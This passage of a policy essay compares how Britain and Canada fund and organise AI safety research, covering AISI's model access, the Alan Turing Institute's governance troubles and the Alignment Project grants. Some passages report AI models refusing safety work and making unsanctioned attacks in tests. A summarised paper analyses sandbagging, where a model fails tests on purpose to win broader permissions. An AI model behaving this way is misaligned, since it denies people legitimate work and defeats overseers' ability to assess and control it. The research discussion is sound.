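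Mythos 5.1 was a more serious loss because Anthropic never put the model on general sale, so waiting would not have helped. In April AISI had found that an earlier version, Mythos Preview, was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. The institute therefore missed the successor to one of the most capable hacking models it had measured. The loss partly overlapped with the pause in AISI's own highest-risk cyber tests.

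AISI mainly lost time on the models that did go on sale. A weakness found after launch can still lead to a better safeguard, but the company has already decided to release the model. On the scale used here, the same finding could score 2 for relevance to that decision a week before launch and 1 a week after.

AISI has continued to work with OpenAI since then. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI again used models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Both models broke into a simulated company network, although nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI does not say whether it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November.

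Commentators disagree about what the interruption means for AISI's future. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and thinks any British strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is unserious. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, worried more about safety than about Britain, because in Brundage's view AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The quick reversal is some evidence against McBride's prediction, but the administration changed its mind twice in a few months and could do so again.

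### Independence without a right of access

Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, calls AISI's old arrangement "a system of patronage". An institute that publishes a report damaging to a company may not get access to that company's next model. Its staff know this, so they might soften a sentence, delay a paper or choose a less awkward question without the company asking them to. Companies also contribute to some public grant programmes, which is another reason to be tactful.

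In voluntary testing, developers control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what becomes public, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Developers have also limited what testers may see and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges like those of employees, but disputes over publishing have already begun. The companies still choose whom to admit. On 9 September, while AISI was shut out of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

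AISI published its report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions on 4 August, and Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model four weeks later. American policy is enough to explain Anthropic's decision, and nothing public connects it to the report, although the timing could look like retaliation. The report also implicated an OpenAI model, and OpenAI still gave AISI its next flagship.

There is also no public evidence that AISI softened or withheld a finding to protect its access, and the available evidence suggests that it did not. It published the unfavourable result on GPT-6 Astra four days after the White House request became known, when it had strong reason to please OpenAI. On 23 October, less than two weeks after access returned, it published a further report on the July incident alongside Anthropic's assessment, and AISI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about the newer models.

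This is reassuring about the reports that exist, but outsiders cannot see which tests AISI decided not to run. Some secrecy is legitimate. The Star reported that AISI's testers once got an AI system to produce a recipe for a lethal mixture, and that the New York Times agreed to leave out the system's name for safety reasons. Naming it might have helped an attacker, but leaving it out also spared the developer embarrassment, and readers cannot judge how much each reason mattered.

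Kalkar and colleagues propose that testers record what they need before testing starts, and that an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes over access. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding information. AISI could adopt part of this without a new law. After each major release, it could publish what it asked for, what it received and how many days it had. Readers would then learn of a refusal within weeks, without having to wait for a newspaper to report it.

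Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A British law could bind companies that sell their models in Britain, and it would have helped with Claude Opus 5.5. It would have been less effective for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. It might also have forced a company to choose between following a British statute and following a White House request.

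### Joint research with DeepMind, and the dismissals at OpenAI

A research agreement can give an institute access that does not depend on the next model launch. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding that extended their work from testing models to foundational research. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, the company announced that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and that the two would publish jointly. Their research topics include how to monitor a model's reasoning and how models affect users emotionally.

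This suits questions that take a long time to study better than a rushed test before a release does. It also brings the two organisations closer, and someone writing a paper with DeepMind's staff is not the best person to judge DeepMind's next model. AISI could give the two jobs to different people. The agreement does not seem to have protected AISI from Washington, if Butcher is right that the October reversal restored access to DeepMind's models as well.

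Testers also depend on a company's employees, who know which questions are worth asking. Kalkar and colleagues list interviews with developers' staff among the evidence an evaluator should have. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

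OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

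The public record does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff tell outsiders, even those it has invited. But employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say will probably say less, and an evaluator could lose useful information even though its formal access stays the same. An access agreement should therefore state which staff may talk to the evaluator and about what, and protect them when they do.

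### Open-weight models as a substitute

An institute that works on open-weight models needs nobody's permission to start or to publish. It can examine the models' internal activity, retrain them, and keep copies for as long as it likes. Other groups can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which is often impossible once a company has retired a closed one. This is better for rigour than most of the access AISI has had.

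The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models has also become fairly small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, close to AISI's estimate. Open-weight models must be further behind the models that companies use internally before release.

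A lag of three months hardly matters to a foundational project that takes two years. If a method for detecting lies works on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a similar method has a reasonable chance of working on a closed model of comparable ability, though someone would still have to check. The lag matters much more to a government that wants warning of a new hacking skill before attackers can use it.

These estimates also compare models' skills, whereas alignment research is often about how models tend to use them. Different companies trained Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5.1, using different data and methods, so studying Kimi cannot establish whether Mythos would sabotage safety research. Public institutes also do not control the supply of open-weight models, since a developer can publish one model's weights and withhold the next one's.

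Researchers can also watch how AI systems behave in use. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of trace that a system escaping human control might leave. These traces include conversations that users post publicly and unexpected connections between computers. The three methods the researchers rank highest need no help from AI companies or intelligence agencies. But they accept that many of the most informative records, such as a company's internal logs, are private, and they have not tested their methods on a confirmed case. Open sources can give an institute grounds to demand access, but they are a poor replacement for it.

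### When the models also do the research

Until recently, access to a frontier model mainly determined what an institute could study, but it may now also determine how much research the institute can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents at Anthropic as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

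Any university could have studied those small models, but fewer can pay for large numbers of capable agents and the computers to run their experiments. A company can also use its unreleased models for its own research, so it may always have better agents than a public institute can buy.

The result covers failures that can be scored, so an agent can repeatedly try to improve the score. Much alignment research has no such score, and someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Models are still poor at this. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. A small institute with good judgement can therefore still choose better questions than a company with thousands of agents,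 though it will probably take longer to answer them.

This makes an interruption more disruptive. During the British interruption in September, AISI's testers could not get new models, but AISI could still use models on public sale. The American restrictions in June cut foreign users off from Fable 5, and a British group that had built its experiments around that model would have had to stop or switch to another. Public institutes should therefore negotiate to use models as research workers as well as to test them, and should make sure their projects can also run on open-weight agents.

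A company's training may also lead some of its agents to refuse safety work, as two Claude models did in AISI's sabotage test. An ordinary customer can only reword the request or try another model, whereas an institute that holds the weights can retrain the agent.

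## The Alan Turing Institute: a national institute run with universities

Britain already had a national AI institute when it founded AISI. The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as a centre for data science and added AI to its remit in 2017. It is a charity based in the British Library in London. Universities helped fund it and had seats on its board, and many of its researchers kept their university jobs. A university network for alignment with a national institute at its centre would have a similar structure.

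### Five universities and a research council

In the 2014 Budget the chancellor, George Osborne, promised £42 million over five years for the new institute. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which gives public money to researchers, invited universities to apply, and more than 20 did. EPSRC chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. According to MACC Hub's *The Alan Turing Institute*, these five and EPSRC became the founding members.

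Alex Chalmers's essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025) is the most detailed critical account of what followed. Chalmers, a technology policy writer, interviewed current and former staff, academics, research funders and civil servants, and quotes them anonymously. Academics who became Turing fellows stayed on their university's staff and often spent no more than two days a week at the institute. One former employee called the fellows "a set of sole traders" with little reason to work together. A fellow's slides, *Turing Fellow’s experience* (2021), also describe the fellows as part-time. The institute had 13 university partners by then.

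Part-time fellowships let a public institute bring in experts it could not afford to hire full-time. But a fellow's promotion probably depends more on the university than on the institute, so fellows are likely to put university work ahead of the institute's projects.

Each partner university also appointed a liaison director as its contact with the institute. According to Chalmers, the director's job in practice was to win as much of the institute's research money as possible for that university.

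### How a national agenda becomes a division of funds

Suppose five universities each pay £1 million into an institute and the government adds £5 million. Each university has one seat on the board, which can spend the £10 million in three ways. The benefits in this example are invented.

| Use of the £10 million | What the universities gain or lose | Benefit to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Five grants of £2 million, one to each university | All five gain £1 million | £12 million |
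| Two grants of £5 million, to the best two groups | Two gain £4 million, three lose £1 million | £16 million |
| A central team employed by the institute | All five lose £1 million | £20 million |

Every university has a reason to vote against the central team, even though it would do the country the most good. The board would unanimously approve the five equal grants, the least useful option. This could happen even if every board member were honest, as long as each looked after the university that sent them.

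Any one of the three losing universities could veto the two large grants. Removing the members' vetoes would not be enough, because the three could still outvote the other two under majority voting. The outcome would change if most of the votes belonged to people whose employers cannot receive the money, or if universities treated their payment as a subscription and expected nothing back.

Chalmers's figures for 2019 fit this pattern. The five founding universities paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, or £1.96 for every pound they contributed. The newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million, or less than 50 pence per pound.

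This does not prove favouritism. A grant pays for research, so it isn't profit. The founding universities also have some of Britain's strongest computer science departments and might have won much of the money in an open competition. The institute could have removed the doubt by publishing who applied for each grant and who judged the applications.

### The 2024 review

EPSRC commissioned an independent review of the institute in 2023 and published it as the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Nick Jennings chaired a panel of six outside experts and one EPSRC adviser. They read the institute's documents and interviewed its staff and partners, as well as people in government, business and other countries. Auditors separately examined the institute's governance and spending.

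The panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality research. In Project Bluebird, the institute worked with Britain's air traffic control service on an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. The panel also praised the institute's software engineers and the *Turing Way*, a handbook on making data science reproducible and ethical. Several foreign and industrial partners liked being able to reach academics from different British universities through one institute.

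The panel's main criticism was of how the institute was governed. The founding agreement involved the board in day-to-day decisions and gave every member a veto, which made some changes slow and difficult. By then the founding universities had stopped contributing to the institute's base funding, so the panel found their powers hard to justify. Other universities complained that the institute competed with them for grants, and some people told the panel that a single university could have done the same research.

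The panel could not tell from the institute's documents how it had used its base funding. It also blamed EPSRC for discouraging long projects by renewing this money one year at a time for a couple of years. The panel recommended at least £15 million a year under an agreement of five years or more, on four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer strategy, a plan to carry it out, and a financial plan.

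EPSRC was a founding member and supplied the review's secretariat, so it had some reason to protect the original design. The panel nevertheless advised EPSRC not to use that design again, at the Turing or elsewhere, without understanding the consequences. This makes the finding on governance more credible.

Jean Innes, who had become chief executive in July 2023, replied that the institute had already rewritten its constitution. The government committed £100 million over five years. The former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague had recommended winding down the institute's functions, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024).

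### Ministers ask for defence research

In December 2024 scores of staff signed a letter saying they had lost confidence in the leadership. Innes was planning to cut jobs and wanted to close or hand over almost a quarter of the institute's 101 initiatives, according to the press report quoted in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*.

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who had renamed AISI that February, wrote to the Turing. Nevett and Kleinman (2025) reported in *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* that he wanted defence and security at the core of its activities. Kyle could instruct AISI because it was part of his department. The Turing was an independent charity but depended on public money, and employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding.

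On 14 August Chalmers (2025) wrote in the online magazine UnHerd that the institute had decided to ignore the letter. The next day Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, told Kyle that the institute would "step up" its defence work (*Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*, Times Higher Education, 2025). They kept environmental and health research where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Meanwhile, whistleblowers had complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the leadership of misusing public money and failing to deliver the institute's mission.

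Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist and long-standing Turing fellow, had already argued against a defence institute in *How to reform a National AI Institute?* (2025). He wrote that such a laboratory might be very good, but that no one would know. He also argued that most of the staff would not be allowed to work there, because Britain has too few AI experts who are British citizens. Commercial partners, some of which paid about £1 million a year, would take their money elsewhere. The institute would lose visiting doctoral students, and owners of sensitive data could not legally share it with people who would not explain how they meant to use it.

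That last objection bears directly on rigour. Crowcroft probably overstated how far the government wanted to go, since the institute kept some civilian work. He called the defence programme "always strong", as far as the public could tell, but objected to sacrificing everything else for it.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the Alan Turing Institute CEO … is stepping down*, Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, also warned that the narrower focus might exclude many academics. Innes resigned in September 2025, and Kyle left the technology department in a reshuffle the same month. Staff told Times Higher Education that the institute needed entirely new leadership (*UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025).

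The cuts also strained relations with the universities. A House of Lords question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), concerned claims that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships. Patrick Vallance replied for the government that the institute was an independent legal entity, a status that had done little to protect its research agenda two months earlier.

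The institute kept to its new direction after both Innes and Kyle had left their posts. In October it announced a programme to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, and hired a former air commodore to advise its board on defence, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). The programme also included research on AI security and environmental forecasting.

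### The April 2026 review and the September plan

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that includes EPSRC, published a further independent review in April 2026. As UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports, the reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They recommended:

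- a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence;
- clearer priorities and stronger governance;
- a return to outside scientific advice and scrutiny;
- closer work with the institute's main stakeholders, including seats for them on the board;
- an agreement with EPSRC on how to measure value for money.

Strategic alignment, meaning how well the institute's work fits its funders' priorities, differs from relevance as defined here. Crowcroft's best examples of the institute's success are two weather prediction projects, Aardvark and Aurora, which both led to papers in *Nature*. Better forecasts can inform many decisions but may still count for little at an institute devoted to defence.

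UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and a set of measures of success, which independent assessors would then examine. This work was led by George Williamson, who became chief executive in May after running a government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* reports that the chair, Gurr, had left just before the review came out.

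It is unclear whether the institute delivered the plan on time, but its direction became public in October. Williamson told The Guardian that the main focus would be "national resilience", including protecting critical systems and detecting disinformation spread by other states (interview summarised in Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*).

The latest news is more favourable. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" and that the institute was on the right trajectory. This may be the assessment UKRI promised. Seven months is too short to show whether the institute's research has improved, though its priorities and accounts could have changed in that time.

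### Why the institute struggled

Chalmers mainly blames the universities' control of the institute for its slow decisions and its reluctance to build a strong central staff. That control may also help explain why the institute was slow to take an interest in language models. Chalmers argues that senior British academics had made their careers in other kinds of AI and doubted that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. According to Chalmers, the institute's publications did not mention language models until early 2023, although newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

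University control was probably not the institute's only problem, because the trouble continued after it changed its constitution in early 2024. The staff revolt came later that year, and in 2026 UKRI's reviewers still wanted stronger governance. However, two years may be too short for a new board to undo the habits of the old one.

The mission was also too broad. Before the institute opened, the government gave it a role in funding financial technology, then added data ethics and AI. Chalmers counts seven lists of priority technologies that British governments drew up between 2012 and 2023. A director would have found it hard to reject a project as outside the institute's mission. Breadth and university control reinforced each other, because a long list of aims makes it easier to find a project for every member.

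The institute's defence and security programme seems to support both explanations. It had its own team and research agenda, and Chalmers's interviewees thought it was the best part of the institute. Chalmers attributes this partly to its distance from academia. But it also had customers who knew what they wanted and a clearer mission than the rest of the institute, so its success cannot show which difference mattered.

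Poor management made things worse. The institute could not explain how it had spent its base funding, a problem that changing its constitution would not fix, and by 2026 it had let its outside scientific scrutiny lapse. But Innes had been in post for only a few months when the first panel described most of these faults, so the institute already needed reform when Innes arrived. Poor management may still explain why the reforms went badly.

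Unstable funding only partly explains the institute's troubles. The 2024 panel found that annual renewals discouraged long projects, but the institute was still within its initial five-year funding commitment when GPT-2 appeared. Its troubles also continued after it received the £100 million. The alleged threat to that money, about a year into a five-year settlement, shows that a long grant gives limited security if a minister can reopen it.

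Crowcroft agrees with Chalmers about the founding design. In the slides for *Ten years of Turing* (2025), he called it "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. He would have included all universities from the start, given the institute its own building and placed it outside London. He also complained that informal messages from government undermined the independence of the institute's research.

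Including every university would be fairer to those left out in 2015, but the example above suggests it would also create more members who expect a share. A building and permanent staff would give the institute a core of people whose careers depend on it. A public alignment institute could work closely with universities if it had such a core and grant recipients did not control the board.

### Safety work

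Much of the institute's safety work concerned the responsible use of ordinary AI systems. Its researchers studied how to verify that models treat groups of people fairly, which the 2024 panel cited as internationally leading work. They also wrote what the panel called the first internationally recognised guidance for policymakers on using AI. Crowcroft points to the institute's research on explaining AI decisions in finance and on protecting privacy in health data. The institute also hosts the UK AI Standards Hub.

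Its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studies newer risks. One of its projects found that AI-generated disinformation had little effect on elections, which is useful to a government deciding whether it needs emergency rules before a vote. Chalmers, who is scathing about the institute's other policy work, praises the centre for engaging with frontier research and giving specific advice.

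The evidence on timeliness is mixed. A former government official told Chalmers that the institute spent 18 months on a technical analysis of Covid that a good team could have finished in one month, and that the pandemic had ended before the analysis was finished. On the scale used here, that analysis scores 1 for relevance. But the 2024 panel praised a health data laboratory, which the institute ran with the Royal Statistical Society, for its work on the government's questions about Covid. Other officials told the panel that the institute could not always respond quickly enough.

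Who paid for a project also affected who could use the result. Chalmers reports that the institute built the consulting firm Accenture a program that detects biased data, and kept the code closed. The Vector Institute in Toronto released a similar tool that anyone could use and inspect. The Turing's own *Turing Way* is also open, so the institute had no fixed policy of secrecy. Separately, the 2024 panel found that nobody had overall responsibility for checking the advice and technology released under the Turing name.

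Little of this is alignment research. The fairness work comes closest because it involves checking whether a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend, but it does not cover capable systems that might deceive their examiners. The institute also had few links with the companies building such systems. Chalmers found that only one of the 25 people on its three advisory boards worked for a frontier AI company. The government set up AISI when it wanted people who could test frontier models.

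Williamson seems unlikely to make alignment a priority. He told The Guardian he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. But he wants Britain to have AI systems it can inspect and use without anyone's permission, and has suggested that the institute could build small models for start-ups. Alignment researchers would be able to study the training data and weights of such models, though the models would probably be far less capable than the ones that AISI tests.

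### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

A university can also close an institute it hosts. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, was among the first academic centres to study the risks of highly capable AI. Its researcher Stuart Armstrong worked with DeepMind on how to interrupt an AI system without teaching it to resist. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher there, blamed a clash between a fast-moving institute and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. Donors had supported the institute generously, but the freeze stopped it from raising more money or replacing people who left. The Centre for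 the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, became independent in 2021 and continued operating after the institute closed. A public funder that places an alignment institute in a university should therefore secure the institute's right to hire, raise money and move elsewhere with its staff and grants.

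## Grants to university groups: the UK Alignment Project and Canada's programme

A government can also pay university researchers directly, without giving their universities board seats or asking one to host an institute. AISI did this in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund started with over £15 million. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business AWS, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

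This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined the Alignment Project, and its total rose to £27 million.

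### How AISI chose 60 projects

The fund supports work on two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides these into problems for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist can find the relevant ones quickly. The institute said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately favoured areas it thought AI safety researchers underrate. Applicants could also propose work on unlisted problems if it addressed either question.

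The UK Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reported that the funded projects came from eight countries.

AISI described the selection process in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI researchers, known as research sponsors, read a short expression of interest from each applicant. The timetable allowed eight days for this, or about 100 a day for 800 applications. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for about three weeks to improve the plan and the budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

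Sponsors could not sit on the panel, so they could not argue for projects they had helped to write. They still had a lot of influence, because the panel never saw the ideas that AISI's staff rejected in those eight days, which was when most rejections happened.

Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's capacity, and "actionability", which AISI explained as producing clear, tangible outputs that meet real needs. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. Pure mathematicians might still find actionability the hardest criterion to meet, although mathematicians and economic theorists did well in this round.

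Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to 60 projects, the average would be £450,000, but the total may include computing credits. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. Grants cover all eligible costs and are paid monthly in arrears. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, so a group that fell out with its host, as the Future of Humanity Institute did with Oxford, could not take its grant elsewhere.

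Winners can also ask for cloud computing and for credits to use companies' models, and they typically have a monthly call with their sponsor. An economics professor who has never trained a language model therefore gets regular advice from someone who has. These calls are a cheap way to connect a central laboratory with universities.

Computing may matter more than money for some groups. Geodesic Research, a small organisation that depends on philanthropy, used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, through AISI. The group wrote in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) that the work would not have been possible without this access. The paper also acknowledges credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

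### An economic theory of hidden ability

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that give people with private information a reason to reveal it. Auctions are the usual example. In September 2026, Bergemann and Morris published a paper on this subject with Andrew Koh, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*.

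Part of the paper is about sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it. The paper describes a model by two quantities that its human designer cannot observe: capability, the size of the set of actions the model can take, and bias, the distance between the model's preferences and the designer's. The designer chooses a mechanism, a rule that fixes what the model may do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris work out the best mechanism for cases where a single number describes both capability and bias. If more capable models are also less biased, the designer does as well as someone who knew both quantities.

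In a simpler example, a company does not know whether its new model is weak or strong. Only a strong model can pass a hard test, but it can also fail on purpose. The company gives broad permissions to a model that passes and narrow permissions to one that fails. If strong models are more trustworthy, the company would want this policy anyway, and a strong model that seeks broad permissions has no reason to fail. If strong models are less trustworthy, the company would prefer to restrict them. But a strong model that expects to be restricted for passing will fail, and the company cannot tell it from a weak one.

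The good news therefore depends on whether more capable models are less biased. AISI's own tests give some reason to doubt that they are, since GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Another part of the paper covers how much alignment, interpretability and control are each worth, assuming the AI can take any action. The best restrictions depend on what the designer believes about the model's bias, and a better interpretability tool changes that belief. A funder could therefore misjudge a new tool's value by assuming the restrictions will stay the same. The paper also covers groups of AI systems, including the use of a weaker AI to discipline a stronger one.

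The paper scores 1 for relevance on the scale used here. AI companies have to decide how much freedom to give a model whose ability they do not know, but they cannot yet derive a set of permissions from the theorem.

### Other funded work

The fund supports several more mathematical projects. Ben Van Roy at Stanford is building a general model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announced that two other economic theorists, Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, had won a grant to study misalignment and trust between people and AI.

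The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Existing optimisers produce good models, but nobody can predict which of many solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed one whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test it at a larger scale. The researchers also want to know whether they can use this predictability to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

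Some of this work began before the grant. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), a January paper from the same line of research, acknowledges funding from the Simons Foundation. A count of the Alignment Project's results should therefore exclude it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) does credit an Alignment Project grant and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is extra training after a model has learned from a vast amount of general text and before developers tune it as an assistant. In alignment midtraining, the material is about how an AI system should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published work on related methods this year, so public money is paying outside researchers to test a technique that companies are developing. Navaie wanted funders to support this kind of checking.

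That paper appeared seven months after AISI announced the grants, which is fast for university research. A project that started in early 2026 and ran for the full 24 months would finish in 2028.

### The second round that did not open

When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. The same date was still on its research priorities page in March. By August, AISI was saying on the project's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

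The page gives no reason. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office that summer and also had to deal with its July incident, so its staff may have had little time to read another 800 applications.

About 700 applicants failed to make the shortlist in the first round. AISI had told them they could revise their proposals for later rounds, but it gave them no individual feedback. A university cannot keep a postdoctoral researcher waiting for a fund that may or may not reopen. A grant programme can lapse because nobody schedules the next call, while closing a central laboratory would mean dismissing staff and answering questions in Parliament.

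### Money from the companies

OpenAI gave the fund $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. A non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised that its money would not influence selection and would only let AISI support more of the projects that had already passed review. This promise is believable for the first round because OpenAI announced its gift four months after the deadline for full proposals. Anthropic and Amazon, by contrast, joined before anyone had applied.

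AISI's announcement lists the amount of OpenAI's contribution but not Microsoft's or Anthropic's. Amazon's computing credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers onto its cloud service. Private investors also offer venture capital to companies with commercial ideas for alignment, in return for a share of the business.

The selection board decides which projects are good enough, but donors may also influence which ones receive money. AISI warned applicants that some funders might use their own scoring methods, which suggests that some donors read proposals. A donor can also direct its money to particular winners, as the Canadian contributors did when they paid for four Canadian projects. The published rules do not mention a donor veto, but if donors can choose among approved projects and money runs short, a project that no donor wants may go unfunded.

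Grant holders' right to publish is also uncertain, though university researchers would normally expect a firm one. In August 2025, AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Individual agreements may be more generous.

The Health Effects Institute, an American air pollution research body partly funded by carmakers, keeps its sponsors out of the selection and publication of research. AISI could commit to the same rule for all its donors and publish which donor paid for which project.

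Conflicts of interest would remain even then, because AISI tests the models of companies that give to its fund. OpenAI's gift is small next to the £66 million a year AISI has reported as its own funding, and the gift goes to researchers outside the institute. AISI's need for access to OpenAI's models probably gives it a stronger reason to be tactful than the gift does.

A less obvious problem is that if outside researchers kept to theory, companies would run nearly all the experiments on their own models, and few other people would be able to check them. OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This is reasonable in that university mathematicians do not need GPT-6 Astra to find an error in a proof about debate. AISI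 chose its theoretical priorities before OpenAI joined, so the company's money does not explain them.

The fund's advisers have conflicts of interest too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has been on the advisory board since the launch, and LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded, won one of the 60 grants. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

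AISI says its advisers guide the fund's "direction and research focus". Separate panels select projects, and AISI's rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest. LawZero might well have won a grant without Bengio's connection to the fund, but AISI put LawZero's project first among its three examples in February without mentioning that Bengio, LawZero's founder, was an adviser. The Alan Turing Institute attracted similar suspicion when its founding universities received more than they had paid in. AISI could address such suspicion by publishing who withdrew from which decisions.

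### Canada's two streams

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and gave it two research streams (Government of Canada, 2025). In the investigator-led stream, academics propose projects to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation funded by governments and private donors. In the other, the National Research Council, a federal research body, leads government-directed projects.

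CIFAR has C$27 million for its stream. In 2025 it committed C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten of these were one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 each (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). That leaves an average of about C$700,000 for each of the other two projects.

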